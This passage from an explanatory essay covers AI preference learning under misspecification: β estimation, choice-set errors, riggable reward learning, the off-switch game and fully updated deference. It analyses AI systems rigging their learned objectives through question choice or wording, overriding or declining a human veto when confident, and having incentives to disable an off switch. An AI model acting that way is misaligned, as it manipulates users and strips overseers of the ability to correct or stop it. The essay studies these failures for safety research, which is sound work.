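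The assistant could build in the check by adding a candidate called "none of these", which assigns every answer a probability of one half. If its probability starts at 10%, it rises to 21% after this pair of answers and to 60% after three such pairs. The assistant could then stop choosing between r1 and r4 and ask her an open question.

Bobu and colleagues do something similar with the rationality parameter. Their robot carries a cup, and a person pushes its arm to correct it. The robot reasons about the cup's distance from the table but has no notion of its distance from the person. If she pushes the arm away from her body and it also dips, an ordinary learner concludes that she wants the cup lower. To avoid this, the robot compares her push u with u\*, the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

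estimated β = k / [ 2 · (|u|² − |u\*|²) ]

where k is the number of dimensions in which she can push. A straight push towards the table is close to the gentlest one, so the estimate is high. A mostly sideways push wastes effort if the table was the point, so the estimate is low and the robot barely changes its objective.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) tested this with 12 people correcting a real robot arm. When the robot lacked the feature that people were correcting, estimating β led to significantly lower regret than holding it fixed. When it had the feature, the two versions did equally well. Participants also noticed fewer unwanted changes with the estimated β, but did not rate the robot as significantly better at understanding or completing the task. This is to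 be expected, because estimating β keeps the robot from learning the wrong objective but does not teach it the missing feature.

The check can fail in both directions. In another test, 12 people guided the arm while keeping a coffee cup away from their bodies, which again was not among the robot's features. From one starting position, the robot correctly found that none of its features explained their movements. From another, some of the routes also happened to avoid a laptop, and the robot became confident that these people cared about the laptop. The flight assistant made the same error with the night flight. The opposite error occurred when people tried to keep the cup close to the table, which was among the robot's features. The robot's best route dropped to the table at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked like noise. Pooling all 12 demonstrations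 gave the right answer.

Bobu and colleagues consider errors like the one with the laptop a more fundamental limitation than the simplicity of their test tasks. With a richer set of candidates, one will more often explain a single input fairly well, and only a lot of varied input will show that none explains all of it. The researchers leave open how a robot should ask for such input.

A low β can also mean either that a traveller answers carelessly or that her reason is missing from the list. Repeating questions can help to tell these apart, because a careless traveller contradicts herself, while one whose reason is missing gives the same odd pattern every time. Even for features the robot does know, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) notes that demonstrations alone cannot show whether a person gave a feature no weight on purpose or was not attending to it. Asking can settle that, but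 only for features on the list. Merker and colleagues' method for targeting poorly taught features likewise requires a given set of candidate features.

The person can also report the problem herself if the menu includes "none of these". This option works best in questions about reasons. A traveller asked "Was it the departure time or the fare?" can answer "neither", but if the assistant asks her to choose between X and Y and Y suits her, she has no reason to reject both. She also has to notice that her reason is missing, which is difficult when she cannot see the consequences.

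### Misjudging what the person could have chosen

Even when the right objective is a candidate, an AI can be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one she noticed. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger pack beside it infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Similarly, if the traveller's phone showed her only flight Y, her choice of Y reveals nothing about her objective, and the belief in r4 should stay at 25%. An assistant that assumes she saw both flights raises it to 73%.

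Freedman and colleagues simulated this in grid worlds with lava, where a person demonstrated the best route she could think of and the robot had the wrong list of routes she might have considered. The effects varied widely:

| Which options the robot wrongly assumed | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Too few, though the best one was on both lists | 0.04 |
| Too many, though the best one was on both lists | −0.04 |
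| All of hers, plus a better one she never considered | 0.23 |
| Some of hers, plus a better one she never considered | 2.06 |

Regret here measures how much worse the robot did than one with the right list, so a negative figure means that the mistake helped. The first two rows mirror each other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the errors cancel on average if the person would choose the same route from either list and each list is as likely to be hers as the robot's. In the last row, regret was sometimes far above the average, reaching 24.7. Freedman and colleagues illustrate this kind of error with a person who had only poor routes to choose from and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list also contained shorter routes with less lava, and the route she chose was the worst on it, so the robot inferred that she liked lava and long journeys.

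"Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference" recommends that a robot err towards assuming that the person had many options. If the person makes a choice the robot thought impossible, the robot can easily detect this, and the paper says it "should certainly be grounds for reverting to some safe baseline policy". Active questioning has an advantage here because the AI displays the options itself, though it still has to make sure that the person looked at all of them.

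### Teaching the AI what is missing

Once an AI has detected that none of its candidate objectives fits, it can ask for the missing feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks a person for "feature traces" whenever its estimated β falls below a threshold. To teach distance from a laptop, the person places the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until they are comfortable, then repeats this from other directions. The value of the feature should fall along each trace, so every pair of points on it gives the robot one comparison, and a trace with 21 points gives 210. A small neural network learns a feature that agrees with these comparisons, and the robot then uses it to reinterpret the correction it could not explain.

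In experiments with a robot arm and a user study in simulation, this approach needed less human input than learning the whole reward from demonstrations and carried over better to new situations. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends it so that a person can teach the features one by one before any task begins. Both methods depend on the person knowing what was wrong, which is more reasonable to assume when she has just pushed the robot's arm than when she has only picked flight Y over flight X. The equivalent for the assistant would be to ask her to rank a few flights by how objectionable they are on the point that bothers her.

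A robot can also learn without a fixed list of features. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) compares such a method with existing ones that rely on known features. When the robot had the full list, the existing methods learned accurately, and two of them beat the new method on one task. The new method matched or outperformed them when the list was incomplete, because a robot that assumed its list was complete interpreted every push as being about the one feature it knew. A learner without a fixed list is somewhat less efficient but less likely to leave something out. It can still misread a correlation, as the flight assistant did, if every example with a night flight also has a distant airport.

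### Questions that steer what the AI learns

An AI that learns an objective while pursuing it may do better, by its own scoring, if it learns one that is easy to satisfy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its objective. A banker's career yields a reward of 10 and a doctor's yields 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its objective by choosing whom to ask, so it asks the mother. It would do so even if asking her carried a penalty of 1 under both objectives, because 9 is more than 1.

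They define two conditions that rule this out, with different strengths. A learning process is unriggable if the AI's policy cannot change the objective that it expects to learn:

Σ P(h | π) · E[r | h], summing over all histories h, is the same for every policy π

A history is everything the AI does and observes, and E[r | h] is the average of the reward functions that the AI considers possible after it. The same must hold from any point partway through. The stronger condition, uninfluenceable, requires that the right objective depend only on facts about the world that the AI's actions do not alter, so that asking merely reveals them:

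P(r | h) = Σ P(r | μ) · P(μ | h), summing over the possible worlds μ

In the parents example, the process is uninfluenceable if the parents are certain to agree, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, since the child expects the same mixture of answers whichever parent it asks, but the choice of parent still affects which career it ends up with. Riggable processes have a worse defect. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, for any riggable process, after a suitable relabelling of its reward functions, the AI would accept an outcome that is certain to be worse under every one of them.

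They also trained simple agents on the parent problem in a small grid, where each step cost 0.1. The agents showed three kinds of bad behaviour:

- An agent that already knew the mother would say "banker" walked over to ask her anyway, because only a recorded answer counted. It scored 9.5 instead of 9.9.
- When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided asking. Until it asked, it gave each career half the weight, so it went for the banker's money and expected 4.9. By the right objective it scored −0.1, and it could have had 0.9.
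- When the answers were independent coin tosses, the agent asked the father because he was closer. The experiment took the mother's word as the right objective, by which the agent scored 2.45 on average. An agent that asked her would have scored 5.0.

The flight assistant could influence the traveller's answers through the wording of its questions. Suppose she has never thought about night flights, and says yes 90% of the time to "Would you fly overnight to save $40?" but half the time to "Would you give up a night's sleep to save $40?" If the assistant adopts r1 after a yes and r4 after a no, and scores its booking by the objective it has adopted, its expected score is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6 points with the first wording and 8 with the second. It will use the first, even though none of the 1.6 extra points come from knowing her better.

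A Bayesian assistant avoids this if it models the effect of the wording correctly. It would discount a yes to the first question, and its belief after either question, averaged over her possible answers, would equal its belief before. The incentive appears when the assistant predicts her answers more accurately than it interprets them. This can easily happen if an assistant that chooses questions by EVOI has learned from experience which wordings lead to high-scoring bookings.

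Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual repair, in which the AI pursues the objective it would have learned if it had followed some fixed policy, such as going straight to the mother. For example, an AI told to maximise the reward that somebody will write in an envelope in an hour's time can write its own. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that somebody would have written if nobody had switched the AI on, writing its own does not help it. For the assistant, the fixed policy could be to ask a neutral question that somebody else worded in advance.

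The repair still requires designers to choose the fixed policy, which determines whose answer counts and how the question is worded. The AI must also work out what the answer would have been under that policy. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so designers would have to settle a great deal beforehand. A simpler precaution is to finish all the questions before the AI starts to act, but this fails if the AI chooses its questions to raise its final score.

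### Preferences formed while answering

Bayesian learning assumes that people already have the preferences they are asked about. Viappiani and Boutilier acknowledge that considerable work in behavioural economics suggests people often construct some of their preferences while making a decision. In a classic result, many people who choose the safer of two bets put a higher price on the riskier one. An assistant that asks such a person to choose and one that asks for prices would learn opposite objectives.

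Viappiani and Boutilier reply that a system still has to find out what people prefer, whether they already had the preference or have just formed it, and that helping people form preferences is useful for a recommender to do. This is a persuasive defence of asking, since a traveller who has never considered night flights may be glad that somebody raised the subject. But it does not answer the worry about rigging, which concerns who decides which preference she forms. If the second wording really does give her objective r4, the assistant that used the first wording has made no error about her, even though it chose that wording because r1 is easier to satisfy.

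By the definitions above, if her objective depends on how the question is worded, no fact about the world determines it in advance, so asking cannot be uninfluenceable. The counterfactual repair still works formally, because it specifies one wording whose result counts, but it cannot show that this wording is the right one. Asking the same thing in several ways at least reveals when she has no settled view. If her answers disagree, the assistant can tell her so and leave the booking to her.

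### Why an uncertain AI accepts a veto

An AI gains from asking only while it is unsure what the person wants, and the same is true of letting her stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that has an action ready and does not know its worth to a human, U. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce the action and wait while she decides whether to press an off switch. If π(U) is the probability that she lets the action go ahead, the robot's incentive to wait is

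Δ = E[ π(U) · U ] − max( E[U], 0 )

A rational human allows the action exactly when U is positive. The formula then becomes

Δ = the smaller of E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0) and E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0)

which is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could have either sign. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the theorem that the value of information is never negative. The human's decision tells the robot whether the action is good.

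In the flight example, the assistant can announce that it will book X and let the traveller switch to Y. If p is the probability it assigns to r4, its incentive to do so is the smaller of 4(1 − p) and 6p, which equals the EVOI of the night question.

The result changes when she makes mistakes. The assistant can ignore an unreliable answer, but if it gives her a veto, it has to accept her mistakes. The table shows the incentive, in points, starting from the usual 25% and adding answers to the night question that are wrong 10% of the time.

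| Answers so far | Belief in r4 | Incentive if her veto is never wrong | Incentive if it is wrong one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 1.50 | 1.05 |
| One "no" | 3.6% | 0.21 | −0.19 |
| Two independent "no"s | 0.4% | 0.02 | −0.38 |
| Certainty that she does not mind | 0% | 0 | −0.40 |

After a single "no", the assistant expects to serve her better by booking X without giving her a chance to stop it. The threshold is a belief of about 7%.

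Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version. A robot that is certain of the human's preferences waits only if she is perfectly rational. For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²,

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(she overrules the robot's best guess)

where π′(U) measures how steeply her approval rises with the action's worth. Uncertainty and good judgment on her part favour waiting, and a strong opinion on the robot's part counts against it. This is sometimes as it should be. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

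### When nothing is left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, raised an objection he calls the problem of fully updated deference. He argues that this kind of AI accepts a veto only because the veto carries information about the objective, and that a capable AI can get the same information by asking questions, reading records or watching what people do. Once it has taken that information into account, a veto gives it almost no new information, and it has no remaining reason to obey. If its final belief is wrong because the candidate objectives or its model of people were wrong, people will need the veto, but the AI will see no reason to accept it.

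The traveller who dislikes the distant airport is an example of this. After her three choices, the assistant's belief in r4 was 99.4%, and it was about to book the day flight from that airport. If her vetoes are wrong one time in ten, offering her a veto has an expected value of −0.58 points, so the assistant books without offering one. Even if she objected, its belief in r4 would fall only to 95%. It would treat her objection as a mistake and book the flight anyway, and she would lose 14 points.

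Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the off switch is the only source of information about the objective in their game. If other sources are available, they say, the robot may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

An AI that has fully and correctly learned a person's objective may still need a human veto, because the person may know facts about the world that the AI lacks, such as that a meeting was cancelled. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues keep the off switch for this reason even when the robot knows the person's utility function exactly. The defence that such an AI doesn't need a veto also assumes that the right objective was among the candidates.

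A second defence is to keep the AI uncertain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lets the human communicate preferences to the robot before it decides, and finds that if she is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. It concludes that designers should avoid machine-learning models that ignore uncertainty. But the game has a single round, so it does not show what happens over many rounds, as the robot's uncertainty disappears. Designers could preserve some uncertainty by setting a minimum probability for each candidate objective. For the flight assistant, that minimum would have to be about 7%, and the assistant would then ask for approval of every night flight, even for a traveller who had approved fifty. Simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also showed this kind of drawback. A robot that was more uncertain than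 the evidence justified had a stronger incentive to wait but was less useful, and the loss grew faster when it had more actions to choose from.

High stakes delay the problem. If r4 describes a medical condition with a penalty of 600 points, the assistant accepts the veto as long as its belief in r4 is above about 0.07%. Two independent "no"s leave that belief at 0.4%, but a third lowers it to 0.05%, which is too low. The protection also requires somebody to have put the medical condition on the list. The "none of these" candidate could stand in for unlisted dangers, but whether the assistant accepts a veto would then depend on the designers' guess about how bad such dangers might be.

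The remaining option is to make the veto a rule that holds whatever the AI believes and however confident it is, as Zhang and colleagues' household robot treats a locked carpet. But the AI's objective gives it no reason to preserve the rule, and a capable planner may find ways around it that its designers did not foresee. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, earlier attempts to write acceptance of shutdown into a utility function could at best make an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.
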